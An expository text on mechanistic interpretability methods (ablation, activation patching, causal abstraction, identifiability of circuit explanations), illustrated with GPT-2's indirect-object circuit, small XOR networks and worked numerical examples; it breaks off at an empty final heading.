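In the small network that detects dogs, setting the leash unit to zero never changed the output, so the network doesn't use that unit. If the output had changed, the experiment would have shown that the unit matters, but not what it computes or which other units it works with. Hu and colleagues separate the inferences that lead from a pattern in the activations to a mechanism. Each inference needs its own evidence:

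| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The information is present | A probe reads it from the activations and beats suitable controls |
| The network uses it | Removing or changing it alters later activations or the output |
| The component has a specific role | Interventions turn out as one account of the role predicts and its rivals do not |
| The roles fit together in a certain way | Interventions on several components, separately and together, and on the connections between them |
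| The account holds across conditions | Similar results with other prompts, methods, training runs or models |

Researchers need not take these steps in order. Hu and colleagues describe a cycle in which later results can show that researchers chose the wrong parts. In the prefrontal cortex, for instance, neuroscientists can decode details of a task from a population of neurons even after excluding every neuron that responds selectively to those details. Someone who studied only the selective neurons would miss the information in the rest of the population.

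### Removing a component

In an ablation, the experimenter removes a component's contribution while the network runs and compares the output with that of an undisturbed run. Later layers still need a number from the component as input, so the experimenter has to supply one. Suppose an attention head outputs h = 12 when the next word should be "Mary" and h = 8 when it should be "John", and the two cases are equally common. The next stage computes h − 10 and outputs "Mary" if the result is positive and "John" if it is negative. In a sentence that calls for "Mary", the result is normally +2.

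| Ablation | Value of h | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero: replace h with 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Mean: replace h with its average | 10 | 0 |
| Resampled: replace h with its value in a "John" sentence | 8 | −2 |

Zero ablation pushes the network toward "John" five times as strongly as any ordinary sentence would, because the next stage relies on h being near 10. Mean ablation removes the information that varies, which is the choice of name, and keeps what is constant. Resampling replaces the right name with the wrong one. Some researchers instead add random noise to the input's embeddings, which can disturb a network as badly as zero ablation does.

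Ablations can test whether components are necessary for a behaviour and whether they are sufficient. Barez and colleagues define a score for each. If M is a measure of performance and S is a set of components, then

necessity = 1 − M(S ablated) / M(whole network),
sufficiency = M(everything except S ablated) / M(whole network).

If a network scores 4 when intact, 1 without a set of components S, and 3 with only S working, then removing S loses 0.75 of the network's performance and S alone keeps 0.75. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing these fractions with those for random sets of components of the same size, since removing enough of any network will damage it.

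A component can be sufficient for a job without being necessary, if another component can also do the job alone, or necessary without being sufficient, if the job takes both components.

Researchers can also remove one kind of information and leave the components in place. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues on how BERT makes verbs agree with their subjects. In "the keys that the man holds are old", "are" must agree with "keys", although "man" is nearer. The relative clause "that the man holds" separates the verb from its subject, so information about where the clause ends would help BERT choose the verb form. The researchers trained a series of probes to tell whether a word is inside such a clause, and so found the directions in the activations that carry this information. They then shifted the activations at the missing verb along those directions to encode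 "inside the clause" or "outside the clause". If BERT uses the information, encoding "inside" should cause more agreement errors and encoding "outside" fewer.

This design can also help show whether an activation represents a feature. Millière and Buckner report three conditions from the philosophy of representation: the activation must carry information about the feature, influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be able to misrepresent the feature. A probe tests only the first condition. If an experimenter makes BERT encode "inside" for a word outside the clause and finds the errors that this mistake should cause, the result is evidence for the other two conditions as well.

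### Copying an activation from another run

Activation patching takes the replacement value from a particular input that the experimenter has chosen for contrast. Millière and Buckner explain it with three runs of a language model:

1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and store its activations. It answers "Paris".
2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is". It answers "Berlin".
3. Run the German sentence again, but replace one component's activation with the stored one from the French sentence.

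If "Paris" becomes much more likely in the third run, the component carries information that affects the answer. Researchers often measure the change in logits, the scores a model gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. Suppose the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Berlin" is 4 for the French sentence, −4 for the German one and 2 after patching. Patching raises the difference by 6 of the 8 points that separate the two sentences, so it recovers 75% of the effect.

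Patching in this direction tests a limited kind of sufficiency. The component's French activation is enough to change the answer, but only while the rest of the network processes a sentence about capitals as usual. To test necessity, the experimenter runs the French sentence and patches in the German activation. If the model still answers "Paris", this component wasn't necessary for distinguishing the countries.

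The direction of patching affects how strictly an experiment tests whether a whole circuit is sufficient. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares two directions. Patching French activations into the circuit during the German run lets information about France leak out along connections outside the circuit. Running the French sentence and patching German activations into every connection outside the circuit prevents this leak, so it is the stricter test.

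Replacing a component's activation changes what every later component receives from it. Path patching changes only what one chosen component receives, so it can show that an attention head affects the answer by altering where a particular later head attends.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* and used it to explain how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is the indirect object, "Mary". A simple rule gives this answer: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave a higher logit to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

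The researchers attribute most of this performance to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes:

| Class | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", find the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | Also signal the repetition, using what the previous token heads copied |
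| S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the name mover heads stop working |

They worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its activation with the one from a matching sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change affect the output only directly, not through other heads. Three heads were important for the right answer, "Mary". Two others worked against it, since replacing their activations increased the model's preference for "Mary".

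This showed that the three heads matter, but they could raise the score of "Mary" in several ways. To test whether they copy names, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. In over 95% of 1,000 samples, that name was among the five tokens whose scores the head would raise most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. In actual sentences, the more these heads attended to a name, the more they raised its score.

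The S-inhibition heads might steer the name mover heads away from the word "John" or away from the position of the first "John". To separate these two signals, Wang and colleagues built sentences in which one stayed correct while the other was reversed. Both had an effect, but the position signal had more. To find its source, they patched the duplicate token and induction heads with activations from other sentences. Activations from sentences with a different position signal did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads. Activations from sentences with different names in the same positions did less than 8% as much. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore mainly pass on the repeated name's position rather than its identity.

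Hu and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence about roles, in which researchers test predictions on which rival accounts differ. Ablating the duplicate token heads would have hurt the model on either account, so that result alone would not have distinguished them. The evidence is thinner elsewhere in the circuit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine the duplicate token heads' weights to see how those heads detect repetition, or work out how the induction heads produce a position signal.

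### Testing the organisation

We can know what several components do without knowing how they depend on one another. Hu and colleagues give an example from research on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, neurons on both sides of a region in the motor cortex show activity that predicts the coming movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered quickly. When they silenced both, it didn't recover before the wait was over. Comparing the two results showed that each side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone could not have established.

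Wang and colleagues likewise tested their circuit by removing sets of heads. They used mean ablation, replacing each removed head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. They called the circuit faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole model. When they ablated all heads outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46 from the intact model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

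A faithful circuit may still omit half of the mechanism. Suppose a model uses two circuits, each of which can do the task alone. Either circuit would be perfectly faithful by itself. Wang and colleagues therefore also required completeness, which means that the circuit and the whole model should still perform alike after one removes the same heads from both. If an explanation included only one of the two circuits, removing that circuit's heads would expose the omission, because nothing would remain of the explanation while the model could still do the task with the other circuit.

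There are too many possible sets of heads to test them all. The indirect-object circuit behaved much like the full model when researchers removed the same random sets of heads, or entire classes of heads, from both. But when a search program chose heads one at a time to make the circuit and the model diverge, it found sets that left their logit differences up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes in ways the researchers could not interpret. So the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

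The third criterion, minimality, requires every head in the circuit to contribute something. A head may seem useless if another head does the same job, so the researchers looked for a set of other heads to remove before testing each one. Removing the tested head then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in every case, which is a low threshold.

Faithfulness alone is a poor guide to which circuit better explains the model. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads, the negative heads and some of the others, had a logit difference only about 0.1 from the model's, closer than that of the full circuit. But it did worse than the full circuit on completeness tests with random sets and whole classes. The search program, however, found sets on which both circuits did about equally badly.

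None of these three tests uses the descriptions of what the heads do, so the scores would be the same if Wang and colleagues had found the right heads but misunderstood all of them. The evidence for the descriptions comes from the separate experiments on copying and position signals.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction can test roles and organisation together. The researcher writes a simple algorithm, pairs each of its variables with a set of activations in the network, and checks whether changing the variable and changing the activations have matching effects. If the effects match for every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

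Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network computes (a + b) + c and stores a + b at a certain site. The base input is (1, 2, 3), which sums to 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, replacing the base input's a + b with the source input's should change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. To test this, the experimenter runs the network on the base input, replaces the activations at the site with those from the source input, and checks whether the output is 12. Geiger and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention.

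The swap is informative because other hypotheses predict other answers. With (4, 7, 9) as the source, every candidate for what the site holds gives a different result:

| What the site holds | Output for base (1, 2, 3) after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |
| a | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| b | 1 + 7 + 3 = 11 |
| c | 1 + 2 + 9 = 12 |
| a + b | 11 + 3 = 14 |
| a + b + c | 20 |

A probe might find a + b at the site in any of these cases if the information happened to be there. The swap gives 14 only if changing the site affects the rest of the calculation the way changing a + b should. Causal scrubbing, a related method that Barez and colleagues describe, uses swaps that should make no difference. For example, (2, 1, 8) has the same a + b as (1, 2, 3), so copying its activations at the site should leave the answer at 6.

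Networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the interchange-intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps with the predicted output / all swaps tested.

With numbers from 0 to 9, the adding network has 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of base and source, so in larger problems researchers have to test a sample. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a logical task small enough to test in full. The task has four possible inputs, which make 16 ordered pairs, and its algorithm has two intermediate variables, so there are 32 possible swaps. One network answered all four inputs correctly but gave the wrong output on six of the swaps, an accuracy of 81.25%. Further training on the swaps raised this to 100% without changing the network's answers to the four inputs. Two networks can therefore give the same answer to every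 input even though only one implements the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using difficult sentences with many words like "every" and "not". A network based on BERT was right 88% of the time and partly followed the structure of a logical algorithm that builds up the answer phrase by phrase. A simpler recurrent network was right only 46% of the time, and the researchers found no such structure in it.

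A variable may also be spread over many neurons. Distributed alignment search looks for such a variable by adjusting a set of directions in the activations until swapping the values along them gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used this search on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. Up to layer 4, they could find each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, every hypothesis about a partial sum was only partly accurate. The best was the sum of the first two numbers, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number while processing the second. So (a + b) + c describes GPT-2's addition on only some inputs.

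The hypothesis that one site holds the complete total was perfectly accurate at every layer, including early layers where the model had not yet added anything. It succeeds trivially because it predicts only that replacing everything relevant to the answer will replace the answer. High accuracy supports an algorithm only if the algorithm has intermediate steps that the network could have failed to match. Even this safeguard could fail if researchers allowed arbitrarily complicated mappings between variables and activations. Pîslar and colleagues propose combining several algorithms and using each for the inputs it fits. Researchers can then choose between explaining more inputs and explaining fewer more accurately.

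### Other methods, prompts and models

The circuit's score of 87% depends on how Wang and colleagues ran the ablation. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other reasonable choices. Ablating connections between heads instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. Scores were lower when they used resampling instead of averaging, or when they ablated heads at every token instead of only at tokens where the circuit didn't include them. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which ablates connections at specific tokens, had a median score well over 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

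The score also depends on how results are averaged across sentences. Suppose the logit differences for two sentences are 4 and 0.5 in the whole model, and 3 and 1 in the circuit. Dividing the averages gives 4/4.5, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues found much higher scores when they averaged the percentages. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, and some outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. It also did systematically better when the sentence began with the repeated name than when it began with the other name.

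Miller and colleagues show that the choice of ablation method partly defines the task, and they don't conclude that one method is right. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resampling replaces these positions with identical ones and makes the connection look useless, while zero ablation destroys them and makes it look essential. Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the true circuit, so three programs that search for circuits by resampling seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues graded them by the standard appropriate to resampling, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

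For the indirect-object circuit, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for studying how GPT-2 comes to output a name at all, and mean ablation for studying how it selects the right name, assuming it outputs one. This advice is reasonable, but it is hard to follow for the broader question because zero ablation disturbs later layers.

New prompts can test an explanation more severely than new measurements on the old ones. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, repeating the other name should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gave away the milk. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors.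 They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary", which their explanation doesn't cover.

The results from other models are mixed. In GPT-2 medium, again only a few heads affect the output directly, but some of them don't attend to the two names, which suggests a more complicated mechanism. Hu and colleagues cite work by Tigges and others in which circuits' algorithms stayed fairly consistent during training and across model sizes while the particular heads changed. If so, the description "find the repeated name and copy the other" should apply to other models more often than a list of heads does.

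### When an intervention misleads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight other heads took over the copying. Before the ablation, four of these resembled name mover heads, while the others behaved in various ways, and one mainly copied the wrong name. Researchers call this self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspect that it comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them, but they didn't test this. According to Hu and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda later found that the amount of self-repair varies from one input to another.

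Self-repair makes important components look dispensable. Researchers can account for this by ablating the suspected backups along with the main components, as the completeness test does. They can also measure what a head adds directly to the answer's score in a run without ablation, where later heads have nothing to compensate for. Wang and colleagues found the backups by repeating their path patching after ablating the main components.

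An intervention can also exaggerate a component's importance by pushing activations outside their normal range. The zero ablation of h did this when it produced −10 in a stage where the value is normally +2 or −2. Hu and colleagues describe something similar in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the region. The immediate disruption occurs partly because the sudden silencing disturbs other regions that receive signals from the silenced one.

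Miller and colleagues prefer averages and resampled values because these usually stay closer to what a network normally encounters. Both can still put the network in a state it wouldn't normally encounter. The average of 8 and 12 is 10, a value that h never takes, and a resampled activation may be normal by itself but never occur together with the rest of the sentence. An experimenter can check whether later activations stay within their usual range and whether different replacement values lead to the same conclusion.

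Patching along a direction that runs through several neurons can mislead in a less obvious way, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). Consider a network with one input x and three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃.

The output equals x, and the information reaches it only through h₃. The output ignores h₁. It would respond to h₂, but h₂ is always zero, so that pathway is dormant. Now take x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source:

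| What the experimenter patches | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction midway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch raises h₁ + h₂ from 1 to its source value of 5 by adding 2 to each unit. The change in h₂ then produces exactly the output expected if the direction held x. This works for every pair of inputs, so the interchange-intervention accuracy is 100%, although the network never uses this direction. Makelov and colleagues reported such cases in real language models, including GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They recommend splitting a direction into the part that later layers ignore and the part that later layers can read, and patching only the readable part. In the example, the effect disappears when only h₂ is patched.

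Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of distributed alignment search, replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad. They argued that intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under it, so the test may reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. Their reply weakens the test as a general filter, but the three-unit network still shows that controlling an output is not enough to explain it. An engineer could use the last patch to set y to 5, but it would give the wrong account of how the network normally gets from x to y.

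### The philosophers' demands on a component

Ablation and activation patching supply the interference and stimulation evidence that Craver and colleagues ask for. They also require that the values match those in ordinary runs, which rules out the dormant pathway. The last patch in the three-unit network fails this requirement because it sets h₂ to 2, a value that no input produces. Researchers can often check this requirement more thoroughly than neuroscientists could, because the network's weights are available.

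Craver's older standard, that an explanation should include all and only the relevant parts, resembles completeness and minimality combined. The search program's results show that the indirect-object circuit doesn't include all the relevant parts. Whether the backup heads belong in it depends on the phenomenon being explained. They belong if the phenomenon is how GPT-2 completes the sentence even when damaged, but the case for some of them is weaker if it is what the undamaged model does. The negative name mover heads belong in either case, even though they weaken the model's preference for "Mary". Explanations of the action potential likewise include the potassium channels, even though these oppose the rise in voltage.

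Philosophers had trouble separating components from background conditions such as the heart's oxygen supply. Circuit researchers partly settle this by choosing what to compare. If they replace a component's output with its average over sentences that have the same grammar but different names, the processing of grammar stays intact and is treated as background. This makes the boundary explicit, but it is still the researchers' choice. Barez and colleagues add a measure called specificity, which is a component's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and several others. If removing a head lowers the target score by 3 and three other scores by 0.5 each, its specificity is 3/4.5, or 0.67. If removing it lowers all four scores by 3, its specificity is 0.25, and it looks more like a background condition.

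Ayonrinde and Jaburi's demand for a causal chain without gaps is harder to meet. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs working in all their experiments and studied only attention heads. GPT-2 small can still do the task when any one MLP after the first is removed, but it fails when all of them are removed. The circuit's three-step description does not include what the MLPs contribute.

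## Can incompatible mechanisms pass the same tests?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a network has a single ideal explanation for a given range of inputs, called the ur-explanation. If they are right, researchers with good enough tests should all arrive at it. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. If two parcels weigh 5 kilograms together on a scale, the total is identifiable but the separate weights are not, and repeating the measurement won't reveal them.

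*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to mechanistic explanations. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only candidate that meets the researchers' criteria. Two explanations are incompatible if they concern the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or assign the same algorithm to different parts of the network. An account of CLIP's training and an account of its attention heads don't conflict in this sense, because they answer different questions.

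*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why identifiability can fail. The first is underspecification, where many models fit the evidence equally well, which mainly affects methods that predict something, such as probes. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone, which mainly affects causal methods such as ablation.

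An invented network illustrates both problems. It computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell whether the network checks for "at least one, but not both" or for "A without B, or B without A". These rules agree on all four possible inputs, so the behaviour underspecifies the algorithm. Looking inside should settle the matter, but this network has four hidden units and answers 1 if y is above 0.25:

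h₁ = max(0, A + B), h₂ = max(0, A + B − 1), h₃ = max(0, A − B), h₄ = max(0, B − A),

y = ½h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄.

| A, B | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | y | y without h₃ and h₄ | y without h₁ and h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two units follow the first rule and the last two follow the second. Either pair alone gets every answer right, so one researcher could report the first rule and another the second, each with a perfectly faithful circuit.

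### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. Their main example computes XOR with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They tried two strategies that researchers use on larger models.

The first strategy looks for a circuit and then interprets it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as if it were a separate network and called it perfect if it gave all the right answers. For each perfect circuit, they went through the layers in order and listed the logic gates, such as AND and OR, that could describe each neuron. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

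A neuron can have several interpretations because its activation can take many values, while a logic gate's output can take only two. The unit h₁ above takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. It can be interpreted as OR if values above 0.5 count as "true", or as AND if only values above 1.5 do. Méloux and colleagues kept an interpretation only if it allowed a consistent interpretation of the later neurons, but a great many passed.

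The second strategy starts with an algorithm and uses interchange interventions to look for neurons that match its intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on the same network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

These totals exaggerate how many different mechanisms there are. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all the matches. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four fit the network perfectly. The first two are

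not (A and B), and (A or B);
not ((A and B), or not (A or B)).

The first two formulas use the same neurons. The first computes "not (A and B)" where the second computes "A and B", so they differ only in whether a high activation means "true" or "false". The other two formulas are related in the same way, which leaves two distinct algorithms instead of four. One of these has an extra step in the second hidden layer, and each fits more than one set of neurons. The explanation is therefore still not unique, though the number of distinct candidates is much smaller than the raw count.

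When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the researchers skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network.

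Changes to training helped only a little:

- Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, but the improvement stopped at about four gates.
- Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of matching algorithms, but not the number of places where each one fitted.
- Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6. But the circuits that remained had more interpretations, so the total rose from 107,000 to 285,000.
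- Unbalanced training data led to more perfect circuits.

Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had more than one explanation.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They gave it three narrow layers near the end so that they could count the circuits there, and found 3,209 that worked. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could be combined with any of these, so the problem remains with more realistic data. Nobody can run such a count on a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently, but say that anyone who expects this should show why.

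These experiments also used weaker criteria than the best ones in use. A circuit only had to give the right answers when run alone. Either half of the invented XOR network would fail Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which removes the same parts from the circuit and from the whole model, and many of the 85 circuits would probably fail it too. The interchange interventions changed one variable of the algorithm at a time, but changing several together can expose further differences.

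### Matching a network to any algorithm

Interchange interventions need a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. Distributed alignment search uses a linear map, matching variables to directions in the activations. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that the test becomes trivial without such a restriction.

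Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, there are activations that would make the network give any answer one chooses.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own and leave at least one spare in every layer.
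5. The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task matches the network perfectly, as long as the interventions use only values that some input could produce. The algorithm and the network must at least give the same answers without interventions, although Sutter and colleagues often say that any network matches any algorithm.

Suppose a network adds three numbers by first computing a + b. A perverse algorithm for the same task first computes d = a − c and then d + b + 2c. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (9, 5, 1) as the source. The source's d is 8, so after the swap the perverse algorithm gives 8 + 2 + 6 = 16. The network never computes a − c, but the following map makes it give 16 too:

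1. Each input has its own pattern of activations, so the map can rewrite the pattern as a new list of numbers, each of which works as a serial number for the whole input.
2. One of these numbers stands for d. This is possible because anyone who knows the input can work out d. A spare number keeps a record of everything else.
3. The swap combines the number for d from (9, 5, 1) with the other numbers from (1, 2, 3). No input produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any activations that are not already in use.
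4. The map chooses activations that make the network answer 16. The third assumption guarantees that there are some.

There are more real numbers than inputs, so the map won't run out of serial numbers or unused activations, and every swap gives the predicted answer. But whoever builds the map has to know in advance what the algorithm would answer, so the map does the computation that passing the test is supposed to show the network doing.

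The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues checked whether training could find one. In their first task, a small network received two pairs of number lists and had to distinguish cases where both pairs or neither pair contained identical lists from cases where only one did. With linear maps, the network seemed to represent the comparison within each pair in its early layers but much less clearly in the third. With a flexible non-linear map, the fit was almost perfect at every layer, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the kind of map. A flexible map also achieved over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

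They then tested Pythia language models on completing sentences with the indirect object. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size before training, when their weights were random. The theorem does not cover these results, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

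Not every match succeeded. In the first task, an algorithm that begins by copying the first list stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think the map wasn't powerful enough. If so, the limits of training give some protection that the theorem doesn't, but they depend on the map a researcher uses and aren't evidence about the network.

### Rocks, walls and programs

Philosophers have had a similar argument about what it takes for a physical object to run a program. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so we can label its condition at the first and third moments "A" and its condition at the second and fourth "B". The rock then goes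 through A, B, A, B. John Searle claimed on similar grounds that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern in the movement of its molecules would have the program's structure.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's labels describe only what the rock happened to do. An object runs a program only if it would also have gone through the right states had it started differently or received other inputs. Chalmers added that a program's state usually has several components, which should correspond to separate parts of the object, and that these parts should affect one another as the program specifies.

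Sutter and colleagues' construction meets Chalmers's requirement about what would have happened, because their map gives the right answer for every permitted swap. It fails his requirement about separate parts, since each number the map produces depends on a whole layer. But requiring every variable to have its own neurons would also exclude features that share neurons, like fur, wheels and writing in the earlier example. A useful restriction has to allow some mixing without letting the map perform the computation.

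In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard defend causal abstraction and argue that it is most useful to study what a system computes in connection with generalisation and prediction. A map that only records the answers for known cases should then fail on new ones. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this when a map for the indirect-object task, trained on one set of names, had low accuracy on another. However, their maps did work on new examples of the kinds used in training. An ordinary test set is therefore too easy, and researchers need to choose new cases that a map that only records known answers would get wrong.

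### Features that depend on the size of the dictionary

Researchers choose the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, and this choice raises a similar problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and inserted features from a larger one into a smaller one. Lin and Liu (2026) report in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that about a third of the larger autoencoder's features were absent from the smaller one.

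A feature may be missing from the smaller dictionary only because there was no room for it. But Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the directions the first had learned, and found that many features of large autoencoders split into combinations of features from smaller ones. For example, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Whether Einstein is one part of the model or three affects what we should expect from an experiment. If later layers use the three features separately, deleting "scientist" should change the model's answers about Einstein's profession but not about his nationality. If they use the three as a unit, the deletion might change both.

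Lin and Liu conclude that if no single dictionary is correct, the choice of features is arbitrary and claims that an individual feature causes a behaviour are unjustified. This conclusion is too strong, because steering with a feature can show that a direction affects the output even if other dictionaries divide the activations differently. The result is still evidence against claims that an autoencoder has found the model's basic parts. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the autoencoder size that suits the task, or looking for basic parts by other means.

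### Two accounts of rearranging cards

Researchers have also disagreed about a network's algorithm when nearly everything about the task was known. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards. Doing one rearrangement and then another always has the same effect as some single rearrangement, and a network can learn which one. Mathematicians call a set of operations a group if they can be combined like this and each can be undone.

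*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiply the two matrices, and compare the product with the matrix of every possible answer. This extends the explanation of addition on a circle, where rotations served as the matrices.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues reported a different algorithm in networks trained on rearrangements of five and six objects. In the simplest case, a coset is the set of all rearrangements that move an object from one particular place to another. Doing rearrangement b and then rearrangement a moves an object from place 1 to place 3 exactly when b moves it to, or leaves it in, the place whose object a puts in place 3. A neuron can compare the place where b puts the object with the place from which a fills place 3. Enough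 of these comparisons determine the whole combined rearrangement.

The two accounts are easy to confuse because a matrix can record the same facts. For example, a rearrangement of cards can be written as a matrix whose entry in row 3, column 1 is 1 if the rearrangement moves a card from place 1 to place 3, and 0 if it doesn't. Finding traces of such matrices in the weights therefore doesn't show that the network multiplies them.

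Wu, Jaburi and colleagues did much to settle the dispute in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024). They found structure that both earlier accounts had missed and gave a more complete explanation that brings the two closer together. They also set a harder test by using the explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. For 45% of the networks trained on five objects, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95%. They got no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. For such a proof, the explanation must account for everything that could change the answer, including the parts of the network that an experimenter would leave running.

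### Narrowing the candidates

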